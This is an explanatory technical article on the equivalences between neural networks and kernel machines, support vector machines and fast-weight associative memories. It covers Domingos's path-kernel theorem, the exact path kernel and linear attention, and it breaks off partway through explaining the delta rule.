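# Explaining neural networks through their equivalence to kernel machines, support vector machines and fast-weight memories

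## Kernel machines, support vector machines and linear memories

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training procedure tunes until the function fits a set of examples. AlexNet, which won an image recognition contest in 2012, had about 60 million parameters, and later networks have billions. Engineers can inspect every parameter and still struggle to explain why a network gives a certain answer, or why it does well on inputs that were not in its training data.

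Researchers have found that several families of neural networks can be rewritten as kernel machines, support vector machines, associative memories or regressions that compute the same function. These older methods are much better understood. Some of the equivalences are exact, while others hold only for infinitely wide networks, infinitely small training steps, very long training or weights chosen by hand.

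The older methods come with theorems about how much a memory can hold before its contents interfere (capacity), how well a classifier will do on new data (generalisation), and which training examples a prediction depends on. In Quanta Magazine's *A New Link to an Old Model Could Crack the Mystery*, the machine learning researcher Mikhail Belkin compared a neural network to a Rube Goldberg machine, in which nobody knows which part is really important, and suggested that a reduction to kernel methods might isolate the engine. Neural networks perform better, though. Support vector machines led the field until AlexNet arrived and deep networks displaced them, so the hope is mostly to understand the newer method through the older one.

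### Kernels and kernel machines

Suppose a program has to sort points into two classes, and no straight line separates them. One remedy is to compute extra features from each point, for instance the products of its coordinates, and to look for a flat boundary in the larger space. The function Φ that turns an input x into its list of features is the *feature map*. A *kernel* is the dot product of two inputs after a fixed feature map (multiply matching entries, then add):

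k(x, x′) = Φ(x) · Φ(x′)

The kernel measures how similar two inputs are. Take k(x, x′) = (x · x′)², with x = (1, 2) and x′ = (3, 1). The dot product is 1·3 + 2·1 = 5, so the kernel is 25. The feature map behind this kernel lists all ordered products of two coordinates. It turns x into (1, 2, 2, 4) and x′ into (9, 3, 3, 1), and their dot product is 9 + 6 + 6 + 4, again 25. The kernel gives this result without computing the longer lists, which saves a great deal of work. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) estimates that a polynomial boundary of degree 4 or 5 on inputs with 200 coordinates may need a feature space of a billion dimensions. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which falls off with the distance between the inputs, has a feature space with infinitely many dimensions.

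A kernel can also be defined without features, as a function of two inputs that is symmetric and *positive semi-definite*. Positive semi-definite means that for any finite set of inputs, the table K of all pairwise scores (the Gram matrix) satisfies Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼKᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for all real numbers cᵢ. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008) show in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* that the two definitions are equivalent, though they call this condition "positive definite". If a kernel comes from a feature map Φ, the sum is the squared length of the vector Σᵢ cᵢΦ(xᵢ), so it cannot be negative. For the converse, they build a feature map from the kernel itself. Showing that a quantity computed from a network is a kernel therefore requires either checking this condition or giving a feature map that stays the same for all inputs.

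A *kernel machine* predicts by comparing the query with stored training examples:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

Here aᵢ is the weight of training example i, and b is a constant. After training, the weights and b are fixed, and only the similarity scores depend on the query. Hofmann and colleagues start with one of the simplest cases, a classifier that averages the feature vectors of each class and assigns a new point to the class whose average is nearer. This rule gives every positive example the weight 1/n₊ and every negative example the weight −1/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples.

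More sophisticated training procedures produce functions of the same form. Suppose a procedure chooses the function that minimises the error on n training examples plus a penalty that increases with the function's norm. The norm is a measure of size, and for kernels like the Gaussian it is large when the function changes rapidly. By the *representer theorem*, every minimiser is a weighted sum of n kernels, one centred on each training example. Even if the space of possible functions is infinite-dimensional, n weights are therefore enough to specify a minimiser.

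### Support vector machines

If a flat boundary can separate two classes, usually many can. A *support vector machine* (SVM) is a classifier that chooses the boundary with the most room on either side. Give each example a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, and let the score of an input be f(x) = w · x + b, with the boundary where the score is zero. The distance from x to the boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The *margin* is that distance for the nearest correctly classified training example. We divide by ‖w‖ because doubling w and b doubles every score without moving the boundary.

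Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, removed this freedom by fixing the product of the margin and ‖w‖ at 1. Maximising the margin then becomes the *hard-margin* problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i

The margin at the solution is 1/‖w‖, though some authors count the gap on both sides of the boundary and write 2/‖w‖. Replacing x with Φ(x) allows a curved boundary.

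For positive examples at (2, 0) and (4, 1) and negative examples at (0, 0) and (−1, 3), the solution is w = (1, 0) and b = −1. The positive points score 1 and 3, the negative points score −1 and −2, and the margin is 1. No boundary can have a larger margin, because (2, 0) and (0, 0) are only 2 apart. These two points, whose scores multiplied by their labels equal exactly 1, are the *support vectors*. The solution always has the form w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with αᵢ above zero only for support vectors. Here it is ½·(2, 0) − ½·(0, 0) = (1, 0). Retraining without the other two points gives the same solution. Substituting the sum for w into the score gives Σᵢ αᵢyᵢk(xᵢ, x) + b, so an SVM is a kernel machine, usually one in which most of the stored examples have weight zero.

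Boser and colleagues used that deletion argument to bound the error rate in a leave-one-out test, which leaves out each training example in turn, trains on the rest, and tests the classifier on the missing one. Leaving out an example that is not a support vector does not move the boundary, so the new classifier still gets that example right. Only support vectors can produce mistakes, so the error rate is at most the number of support vectors divided by the number of examples. Cortes and Vapnik state a matching bound for new data, in which the expected probability of a test error is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. The bound does not include the number of dimensions. They found a ratio as low as 0.03 on a real problem, with a boundary in a billion-dimensional feature space.

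The guarantee concerns an average over possible training sets, and it assumes that the boundary separates the training data without error. (Cortes and Vapnik's own contribution was the *soft margin*, which allows violations but penalises them.) The guarantee is also only an upper limit, and Boser and colleagues warned that the solution with the largest margin need not generalise best.

### Gradient descent, attention and associative memory

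Nearly all neural networks learn by *gradient descent*. Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function L measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the wanted ones, and the gradient ∇L lists the derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. Each training step moves the weights slightly against the gradient, w ← w − η∇L, where the learning rate η sets the step size. This is repeated many thousands of times. Much of a network consists of *linear layers*, which multiply their input by a weight matrix, y = Wx, with simple nonlinear functions in between. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule backward through the layers, starting from the network's output. In doing so, it yields the derivative of the loss with respect to each layer's output.

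*Attention* is the central operation of the transformer, the architecture behind language models such as OpenAI's GPT series. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes the computation. The layer receives a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplies each vector by three trained matrices to get a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token so far. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, with the largest score getting the most weight. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The output is the weighted average of the values. Each new token adds a key and a value to the layer's memory, so the memory grows with the length of the text.

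Leave out the softmax, use the raw dot products as weights, and the output for a query q is Σₜ vₜ(kₜ · q). Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, call this unnormalised dot attention. It is the same calculation as a much older device, the linear *associative memory*. An associative memory is a store that returns a value when queried with a key, and Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, put the whole store into a single matrix. For each pair, multiply every entry of the value by every entry of the key, which gives a table (the *outer product*, vkᵀ), and add the table to the matrix: M = Σₜ vₜkₜᵀ. To recall, multiply the matrix by a key:

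M kᵣ = ‖kᵣ‖² vᵣ + Σₜ≠ᵣ (kₜ · kᵣ) vₜ

The first term is the wanted value, up to scale. The rest is what Kohonen called crosstalk, the contribution from every other pair whose key overlaps with this one. If all the keys are orthogonal, the crosstalk is zero, and if they also have equal length, a single constant corrects the scale and recall is perfect. A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so this method can store at most d pairs without crosstalk.

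An imperfect key may still retrieve a stored pattern well enough. In one simulation, Kohonen superimposed two black-and-white patterns on a grid of 140 points, using 4,000 randomly connected memory elements instead of the 19,600 in a complete matrix. A key that strongly resembled one of the patterns retrieved that pattern with some gaps, which Kohonen attributed to the incomplete matrix.

### The primal and dual forms of a linear layer

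Training a linear layer by gradient descent writes an associative memory of just this kind. Let gₜ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output on training input xₜ. Changing the weight in row i and column j changes output i in proportion to entry j of the input, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is entry i of gₜ times entry j of xₜ. The gradient for the whole matrix is therefore the outer product gₜxₜᵀ. Write eₜ = −ηgₜ for the *error signal*, with the minus sign and the learning rate folded in. Each training input then adds eₜxₜᵀ to the weights, and after T of them

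W = W₀ + Σₜ eₜxₜᵀ

where W₀ holds the starting weights. This is the *primal* form. Apply it to a query x and move the brackets, and the *dual* form appears:

Wx = W₀x + Σₜ eₜ(xₜ · x)

On the right stands unnormalised attention over the layer's training history, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values.

For example, a layer with one output and starting weights of zero might be trained on the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), with error signals 2 and −1. Its weights become 2·(1, 0) − 1·(1, 1) = (1, −1). For the query (3, 1), these weights give 1·3 − 1·1 = 2. The stored examples give the same answer, because the query's dot products with the two training inputs are 3 and 4, and 2·3 − 1·4 = 2. The example also shows crosstalk. When the query is the first training input, (1, 0), the layer returns 1 instead of the stored error signal of 2, because the second input overlaps with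 the first.

Irie and colleagues stress that none of this is new. They trace it to *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition* (Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr, 1964), which dealt with the perceptron, an early network that in its basic form has a single trained layer. Aizerman and colleagues proved that the perceptron is one realisation of their method of potential functions (now called kernels), and concluded that their convergence theorems also established the perceptron's convergence. Hofmann and colleagues describe the reverse, with the perceptron's theorem applied to potential functions. On either account, researchers were already using the correspondence in the 1960s to apply a theorem about one method to the other.

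The dual form takes far more storage than the weights. One layer in Irie and colleagues' digit-recognition network has 800 inputs and 800 outputs, and therefore 640,000 weights. Training ran for 3,000 steps with 128 images each, so the dual form of that layer holds 384,000 key-value pairs, or about 614 million numbers. Building it also requires a record of the layer's inputs and error signals during training, because the final weights do not determine them. The weights (1, −1) in the worked example could also have come from a single training input (1, −1) with error signal 1. In a deep network, the identity applies to one linear layer at a time. An upper layer's keys are the outputs of the layers below it at each training step, and those layers were changing too.

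### Four kinds of equivalence

The primal and dual forms of a linear layer trained by gradient descent give exactly the same output for every query, whatever the trained weights are. This identity can therefore be applied to any such layer without testing it first. However, it also holds for a network trained on randomly shuffled labels, so it cannot by itself explain why a useful network generalises and that one does not.

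Much of the recent interest comes from *limit results*, which hold as a network's width goes to infinity or the size of its training steps goes to zero. An infinitely wide network with suitable random starting weights trains exactly like a kernel machine with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) makes its claim for networks of any architecture by letting the step size go to zero. An actual trained network has finite layers and took finite steps, so a limit result shows only that it behaves like the kernel machine to the extent that it is close to the limit, and that closeness has to be measured. Google researcher Chiyuan Zhang was referring to this gap when telling Quanta Magazine that "there are some dots that still need to be connected".

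An *existence result* is a claim that some choice of weights makes a network carry out the older method. The dual form supplies an example. Suppose a transformer's prompt contains pairs (xₜ, yₜ), and we fit a linear predictor to them with one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, starting from zero. The error signals are then ηyₜ, and the prediction for a new input x is Σₜ ηyₜ(xₜ · x). An attention layer without softmax computes exactly this sum if its key and query matrices copy out the x part of each token and its value matrix copies out the y part, multiplied by η (the new input's own y slot holds zero). So an attention layer can do a step of regression on examples in its prompt, which is one candidate account of *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt with no change to its trained weights. The construction is no evidence about whether a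 given language model does anything like this, because that depends on the weights it learned in training. Researchers have to examine the model itself to find out.

A *long-training result* describes the direction that the weights approach if training continues indefinitely. One such result covers a linear classifier with no constant term, trained on two separable classes with the logistic loss, a penalty that shrinks as the correct class's score rises but never reaches zero. If the step size is small enough, gradient descent makes the weights grow without bound, while their direction approaches that of the hard-margin SVM. The theorem does not establish how close the weights had come to that direction when training stopped, and it does not by itself extend to deep networks.

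Some researchers hold that a correspondence reveals what a trained network is. Domingos, for example, writes that deep networks "are in fact kernel machines". Others, including Irie and colleagues, use the correspondence as a tool, for instance to show which training examples a layer draws on for a given input. Sceptics reply that it restates the network in new notation and leaves whatever was puzzling about the network just as puzzling.

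## The claim that every trained network is a kernel machine

The dual form rewrites one linear layer at a time, whereas Domingos rewrites the output of the whole network. His result applies to any architecture or width and requires only that the network was trained by gradient descent. In the slides for a talk, *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, Domingos says that deep networks are "just kernel machines with a particular kernel", contrary to the common belief that they discover new representations of their data.

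An obvious objection to this claim is that a kernel machine amounts to a network with one hidden layer, and a deep network can represent some functions exponentially more compactly than a shallow one. Domingos replies that the functions a network can represent matter less than those its training procedure makes it learn, and that gradient descent constrains the learned network enough to give it the form of a kernel machine.

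### From gradient descent to a kernel machine

Write f(x) for the network's output on an input x, taken to be a single number, and ∇f(x) for the list of its derivatives with respect to every weight. The *tangent kernel* is the dot product of these gradients at two inputs, for one setting of the weights:

∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

When the tangent kernel between x and x′ is large and positive, a small weight change in the direction that raises the output on x′ fastest also raises the output on x. For a linear model f(x) = w · x, the gradient with respect to w is x, so the tangent kernel is the dot product x · x′.

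The derivation starts from the usual update, w ← w − η∇L. Dividing the change in the weights by η gives −∇L. As η goes to zero, the weights trace out a smooth curve, and the quotient becomes a derivative with respect to training time t:

dw/dt = −∇L

This idealised form of training is called *gradient flow*. By the chain rule, the output on a fixed query x then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = ∇f(x) · dw/dt = −∇f(x) · ∇L

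The loss is a sum over the training examples, and it depends on the weights only through the network's outputs on those examples. Let ℓᵢ′ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output f(xᵢ). Applying the chain rule again gives ∇L = Σᵢ ℓᵢ′ ∇f(xᵢ), and therefore

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ ℓᵢ′(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ)

where Kₜ is the tangent kernel at time t. At each moment, every training example moves the output on the query by an amount proportional to its own remaining error and to its current similarity to the query. Adding up these contributions from the start of training to time T gives

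f_T(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ ℓᵢ′(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

Domingos then defines the *path kernel* K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt, which is the tangent kernel added up along the route that the weights took. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by the path kernel produces the theorem:

f_T(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b, with aᵢ = −∫ ℓᵢ′ Kₜ dt / ∫ Kₜ dt and b = f₀(x)

The coefficient aᵢ is an average of −ℓᵢ′ over training, weighted at each moment by the similarity of the example and the query. The constant b is the output of the untrained network. The path kernel is itself a kernel, because a sum of kernels is a kernel. For a linear model it is the dot product of the inputs multiplied by the training time, which recovers the old result about the perceptron.

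### What Domingos concluded

Integrating the gradient-flow equation for the weights gives w_T = w₀ − Σᵢ ∫ ℓᵢ′ ∇f(xᵢ) dt. The trained weights are the starting weights plus a weighted sum of gradients, each computed on one training example. Domingos therefore describes the weights as a superposition of the training examples, and running the network as comparing the query with all of them at once.

On this view, networks are also an efficient way to run a kernel machine. Standard methods compute the kernel for every pair of training examples, a table of 3.6 billion entries for 60,000 examples. A network never builds that table, and its time to answer a query does not grow with the number of examples.

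Domingos expects the theorem to make networks easier to interpret. A common way to explain a prediction is to look for training examples close to the query, and the theorem specifies the space in which to measure closeness. Distant inputs can be close together in gradient space, as the maxima of a sine wave all are. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, found the reverse in a two-layer network trained on a square wave, where points near a jump could be close together on the axis but far apart in gradient space.

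The theorem would also explain why networks often seem to memorise and replay examples they were trained on, and why they can fail abruptly as a query moves away from the nearest training example. Domingos notes that kernel methods in high-dimensional spaces do the same.

Domingos's most contentious conclusion is that a deep network relies on predefined features, just as other kernel machines do. In his account, these features are the gradients of a function that the engineer fixed by choosing the architecture, and gradient descent only selects among them. A convolutional network (one that applies the same small filter at every position in an image) thus owes its tolerance of shifted images to a kernel that its designers built in. If this is right, learning new representations is still an unsolved problem, and Domingos suggests looking for other methods. But the features are predefined only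 in the sense that the architecture fixes the formula for the gradient. The gradient's value depends on the current weights, so the features that the path kernel adds up can change as the network learns.

### Small steps and coefficients that depend on the query

The derivation is exact only for infinitely small steps. Domingos argues that learning rates must be small anyway, for example 0.001, or training diverges. He leaves open how well the kernel form holds at larger rates.

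The coefficients depart further from an ordinary kernel machine, in which a training example has the same weight for every query. In the theorem, aᵢ depends on when during training the example resembled the query. Suppose training consists of two stretches of unit length. During the first, −ℓᵢ′ is 2, and during the second it is 0, because the network has by then fitted the example. The tangent kernel between the example and query A is 3 in the first stretch and 1 in the second. For query B, it is 1 and then 3. The path kernel is 4 for both queries, but the example contributes 2·3 + 0·1 = 6 to the output on A and 2·1 + 0·3 = 2 to the output on B. Dividing by the path kernel gives a coefficient of 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so no fixed coefficient works for both queries.

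Domingos acknowledges the dependence, and replies in the slides that the query affects the coefficients only through kernels. The original paper also offers a variant with the loss derivative inside the integral, which makes every coefficient equal to −1. But the function inside the sum then includes the error on the training example and not on the query, so swapping the two inputs changes the result, and a kernel must be symmetric. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to a similar construction in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*. They also point out that b depends on the query, since a network with random starting weights gives different outputs for different inputs.

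### The exact path kernel

Bell and colleagues removed these conditions for classifiers. Their starting point is that an actual training step moves the weights in a straight line, from w₀ to w₁ in the case of the first step. The output on a query changes along that line by the integral of ∇f(x) · (w₁ − w₀), with ∇f(x) taken at each point on the way. The displacement w₁ − w₀ does not vary along the line. It equals −η Σᵢ ℓᵢ′ ∇f(xᵢ), with every training gradient taken at w₀, because that is where the training program computed it. For any step, therefore,

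change in f(x) = −η Σᵢ ℓᵢ′ (average of ∇f(x) along the step) · (∇f(xᵢ) at the start of the step)

This involves no approximation, however large the step. The training gradients stay fixed during the step, and only the query's gradient varies.

A network with two weights shows the difference. It computes f(x) = w₁w₂x, where w₁ and w₂ are now single weights that start at 1 and 0. Its gradient is (w₂x, w₁x). Training uses the single example x = 1 with a target of 2, half the squared error as the loss, and a deliberately large learning rate of 0.5. The first step takes the weights to (1, 1) and the second to (1.5, 1.5), so the trained network computes 2.25x. A sum that uses only gradients from the start of each step gives x for each step, or 2x in total. But during the second step, the query's gradient grows from (x, x) to (1.5x, 1.5x), with an average of (1.25x, 1.25x). The dot product of this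 average with the training gradient (1, 1) is 2.5x. Multiplying by the learning rate and the remaining error of 1 gives 1.25x for the second step, which brings the total to the correct 2.25x.

The formula treats queries and training examples differently, so it does not yet define a symmetric function. Bell and colleagues solve this by making two copies of the input space and labelling each point as a training example or not. The feature map takes the gradient at the start of the step for training examples and at the current position along the step for other points. The *exact path kernel* of a step is the dot product of two points' features, averaged over the step. Like any dot product of features, it is symmetric and positive semi-definite. However, the same image has different features as a training example than as a query, so the kernel's value can jump between the two cases.

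### Why the result needs cross-entropy

Each training step now yields an exact kernel machine with its own coefficients, −ηℓᵢ′, and the network is the sum of all these machines plus the initial output. Bell and colleagues call the collection an ensemble. Merging it into one machine requires each example to have the same coefficient in every step. In the two-weight network the coefficients were 0.5·2 = 1 in the first step and 0.5·1 = 0.5 in the second, so the two machines do not merge. Coefficients normally change between steps with squared error, because the derivative is proportional to the remaining error, which changes as the network learns.

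Classifiers usually train with the *cross-entropy* loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Its derivative depends on what counts as the network's output. Suppose training raises p from 0.1 to 0.9. If the output is the probability itself, as in Domingos's treatment, the derivative is −1/p and goes from −10 to about −1.1. If the output is the raw score before the softmax, the derivative for the correct class is p − 1 and goes from −0.9 to −0.1. Bell and colleagues treat the softmax and the logarithm as part of the network, so the output is log p. The loss is then minus the output for the correct class. Throughout training, its derivative is −1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Because the coefficients don't change from step to step, the kernels of all the steps add up to one kernel.

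The changing error is still present, but it is now part of the kernel. The gradient of log p with respect to the correct class's raw score is 1 − p, so an example that the network already classifies with confidence has a small gradient and little similarity to any example. In an SVM, the coefficients determine which examples matter, but here they contain only the label and the learning rate, so the kernel determines how much each example matters.

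The remaining condition is a constant b, so Bell and colleagues set all weights in the final layer to zero before training. Every class then starts with the same raw score, and with three classes the initial output is log(1/3), about −1.10, for every input. Without this step, the representation with a constant b is only approximate, and the error depends on how much the initial outputs vary.

The literal reading is strongest for classifiers trained in this way. A symmetric, positive semi-definite kernel, a fixed coefficient for each training example and a constant together reproduce the network's output on every input. This holds for finite widths and step sizes. For other losses, Bell and colleagues prove only the ensemble form and leave open which further conditions would reduce it to a single kernel machine.

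### What the exact kernel showed

Bell and colleagues first tested the formula on 1,000 artificial data points from each of three overlapping clusters in 100 dimensions. They trained a network with one hidden layer and approximated the average along each training step by sampling 100 points along that step. The kernel machine matched the network's outputs to within the computer's rounding error.

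They then computed the kernel of a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and varied the number of points sampled per training step. With a single point, the calculation reduces to the path kernels used in earlier work, including Domingos's, and the predictions visibly differed from the network's. They got a close match only with careful integration, using 200 points per step. They show the mismatch only in plots, not as a number, but it is evidence against Domingos's argument that ordinary learning rates are small enough. Both networks were small, and both were trained using the entire training set at each step, which is rare in practice.

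The kernel they found looks unlike one a person would choose. They used it in a Gaussian process, which estimates the uncertainty of each prediction a kernel model makes. With a Gaussian kernel, similarity falls and uncertainty rises as a query moves away from the training data. With their kernel, on the three-cluster problem, similarity rose and estimated uncertainty fell as the query moved away in most directions. This fits the tendency of networks to make confident predictions on inputs unlike their training data. It also complicates Domingos's explanation of brittleness, which relies on kernels becoming uninformative far from the training examples.

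The contributions of training points were not proportional to their distance from the query either. Points near the boundaries between classes counted slightly more than others of their class. Bell and colleagues explain that late in training, only examples the network still gets wrong produce sizeable gradients. They conclude that most contributions to a prediction reflect an overall change in the network's internal representation, built from a wide range of data. This makes the superposition harder to use than Domingos's account suggests, because a prediction may not trace back to a few similar examples.

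Computing the kernel requires the full training trajectory; as with the dual form, the final weights are not enough. Bell and colleagues saved the network's weights after every step, then reloaded each saved state to compute the gradients of all the training examples. For the 640,000-weight layer in Irie and colleagues' digit network, saving the weights at each of the 3,000 training steps would take 1.9 billion numbers, about three times the size of the layer's dual form. At 200 points per step, every query would also require 600,000 gradients.

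Even when the training trajectory is known, the share of an output change credited to each training example can depend on the route assumed between two saved states. Bell and colleagues note that a straight line is not the only valid route, and that changing the weights one at a time would reproduce the same outputs. The total change in the output over a step is the same for every route.

### Random batches, momentum and adaptive step sizes

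Most networks are trained with *stochastic gradient descent*, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. The exact formula of Bell and colleagues covers this method if the sum for each step includes only the examples in that step's batch. It also covers other methods that compute their steps from training gradients, including those that vary the step size. Domingos had sketched a similar extension to random batches and left other variants of gradient descent as an open problem.

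Guo and colleagues took that problem up in *On Interpolation Formulas*. They model the random steps as a continuous process with noise, and prove that the network's *expected* output, averaged over the random choice of batches, has Domingos's form plus an error proportional to the learning rate. They prove versions for three further training methods:

- *Momentum* keeps a running average of past gradients and moves the weights along it. In the formula, an example's influence continues after the step in which it occurred and decays exponentially. At the common setting of 0.9, it falls to about a third after ten steps.
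- *RMSprop* takes smaller steps for weights whose recent gradients have been large. The dot product in the tangent kernel weights those directions less in the same way.
- *Adam*, a very widely used method, combines the two. Its error term shrinks only with the square root of the learning rate, so a rate 100 times smaller guarantees only a tenfold improvement.

The theorems for RMSprop and Adam assume that the running averages extend over more and more steps as the learning rate falls, but practitioners usually keep these settings fixed. All the theorems also require smooth functions. ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, are not smooth, so the theorems cover networks that use them only within regions of the weights where no unit switches on or off. Guo and colleagues leave the general case to future work, although the image classifiers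 in their experiments use ReLU.

An expected output is also only an average over training runs, and a particular network's output can differ from it. In a second paper, *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) trained a small classifier 20 times from the same starting weights, changing only the order of the batches. The final outputs varied considerably between runs with batches of 4, especially near the class boundary, but the variation nearly vanished when every batch contained all 800 training points. They also bound how far a single run can be from the average, but the bound grows exponentially with training time.

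The same paper derives the leading correction for finite steps. In ordinary gradient descent, it is half the learning rate times a second kernel sum, in which the dot product of two gradients gives more weight to directions where the loss curves sharply. The corrected formula passed a test on a network with eight hidden units, fitted to 20 points. Halving the learning rate halved the error of Domingos's formula and cut the error of the corrected formula to a quarter. Random batches add a term that combines batch noise with the curvature of the network's output. This term does not measure the similarity between the query's gradient and a training example's gradient, so at this level of precision the expected output is no longer just a sum of kernel similarities.

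### Generalisation and generative models

Morel, Guo and He (2026) describe training as memory in *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization*, the slides of a lecture Morel gave in Erlangen in June. The network stores its errors on the training examples along the path of the weights and retrieves them through the path kernel when it makes a prediction. On this account, a network interpolates between its training examples and should fail on inputs whose gradients point in directions that training never used.

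*On Interpolation Formulas* shows how this can happen with a small example. A ReLU network with six hidden units learns the line y = 2x + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. If one unit switches on only above x = 2, no training example activates it, so its gradient is zero throughout training and its weights never change. The untrained unit then contributes to the output for inputs above 2, and the error on test inputs stays higher than in a network whose units all switch on within the training range.

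Guo and colleagues generalise this into a theorem. Once training has settled, the remaining error lies almost entirely in the *null space* of the tangent kernel, which contains the patterns of error that no small change of the weights would reduce. This nearly restates what it means for training to have settled. The proof also computes the gradient from the error over the whole data distribution instead of a finite training set, so it does not address how well a network performs when trained on only a sample.

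The experiments give the interpolation view some support. According to the table in Morel and colleagues' slides, a network trained on handwritten digits classified 77 of 100 printed digits correctly. It tended to do better on digits whose gradients resembled those of the training images. An earlier source for the idea is Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, which discusses Domingos's theorem. Guo and colleagues summarise it as finding that networks extrapolated perfectly in simple cases but failed on more complex tasks when the test samples differed greatly from the training set.

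The formula extends to networks that generate images. A *diffusion model* learns to predict the noise added to images in varying amounts, and generates a new image by removing noise in stages. The network receives the noise level as an input. Guo and colleagues argue that nearby noise levels should therefore produce similar gradients, so a prediction at one level draws mainly on training examples from similar levels. They derive the kernel sum but do not measure this locality, which they infer from the way the noise level enters the network.

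In a *generative adversarial network*, a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. Sometimes the generator produces only a few kinds of image, a problem called mode collapse. Assuming that the discriminator is always optimal, Guo and colleagues derive a path-kernel formula for the generator too. The formula shows how a preference for certain kinds of image, once it arises for some of the generator's random inputs, can spread to other inputs with similar gradients. They add that the formula cannot explain why the preference first arises, because that depends on the interaction between the two networks.

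## The claim that attention is a fast-weight memory

Describing a trained network with the path kernel requires a record of its training that almost nobody keeps. Describing an attention layer as a memory requires no such record, because the stored examples are the keys and values computed from the input text. If the layer has no softmax, those pairs form a linear associative memory of the kind Kohonen described, whatever weights training has produced. Some researchers therefore treat this identity as an account of what the layer does. On this view, the layer stores and retrieves associations, and it fails in the same ways as other linear associative memories.

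Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) made an influential case that attention is a fast-weight memory in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*. They used the theory of associative memories to predict where linear attention layers would fail, and then changed how those layers write to memory.

### A weight matrix that changes during reading

An ordinary attention layer compares each new token with every earlier one, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. *Linear attention* avoids this by replacing the exponential inside the softmax. In softmax attention, the value vₜ gets a weight proportional to exp(kₜ · q), which is itself a kernel. Linear attention uses Φ(kₜ) · Φ(q) instead, where Φ is a feature map with a finite number of features, none of them negative. The output for a query q is then

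Σₜ vₜ (Φ(kₜ) · Φ(q)) / Σₜ (Φ(kₜ) · Φ(q))

The query's features appear in every term, so the layer can add up everything else before it has the query. It keeps a matrix M for the numerator and a vector z for the denominator, and updates both with each token:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + vₜΦ(kₜ)ᵀ and zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + Φ(kₜ)

The output is MₜΦ(q) divided by zₜ · Φ(q). The division can make training unstable, and many later designs drop it. Once the layer has added a token to M and z, it no longer needs that token's key and value. With 64 features and 64-dimensional values, M has 4,096 entries no matter how many tokens the layer has read. Softmax attention can't use this shortcut, because the feature map of the exponential kernel is infinitely long. Irie and Gershman conclude that without the softmax, a layer that keeps every key and value can do no more than one that keeps a single matrix of fixed size.

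Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, had described nearly the same system in the early 1990s. It had a slow network, which learned by gradient descent and whose weights stayed fixed after training, and a fast network. For each input in a sequence, the slow network produced two vectors, and the system added their outer product to the fast network's weights. In linear attention, the *slow weights* are the trained matrices that produce the keys, values and queries, and the *fast weights* are the entries of M. Schlag and colleagues call the two systems formally equivalent apart from the normalisation.

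The outer product keeps the slow network small, because the network needs only 128 outputs per token to produce a key and a value, instead of the 4,096 it would need to set every entry of M directly. Kohonen and other early designers of associative memories supplied the patterns to store, whereas Schmidhuber's slow network learned which keys and values to write.

### Capacity and the delta rule

If linear attention is an associative memory, it has the same limit as Kohonen's matrix, which can store at most d key-value pairs without crosstalk, where d is the number of features in each key. A layer that processes more than d tokens may therefore exceed its capacity, depending on how many separate associations it has to keep.

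Schlag and colleagues tested this with a retrieval task. A model read a sequence of random key-value pairs and then had to return the value for one of the keys. The keys had 64 dimensions, and the number of pairs ranged from 20 to 600. Standard linear attention, with 64 features, began to make errors at about 60 pairs. The team also designed a feature map that sets negative coordinates to zero and then multiplies pairs of coordinates, so that different keys tend to activate different features. In two dimensions, it gives each quadrant of the plane its own feature. Versions with 128, 256 and 384 features began to fail as the number of pairs approached the number of features. Softmax attention did best, although it had trouble converging fully with more than 500 keys.

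Each version failed where the capacity argument implied it would. However, the task suited the argument well, because every pair was equally likely to matter and the models had been trained only to recall.

A small example shows both the problem and the remedy that Schlag and colleagues proposed. Store the value 5 under the key (1, 0), then the value 1 under the key (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. Adding the outer products gives

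M = 5·(1, 0) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (5.6, 0.8)

The first key now returns 5.6 instead of 5. The second returns 5.6·0.6 + 0.8·0.8 = 4.0 instead of 1, because the result includes 0.6 of the 5 stored under the first key.

The *delta rule* looks up the new key before writing, and writes only the difference between the wanted value and the value now stored there:

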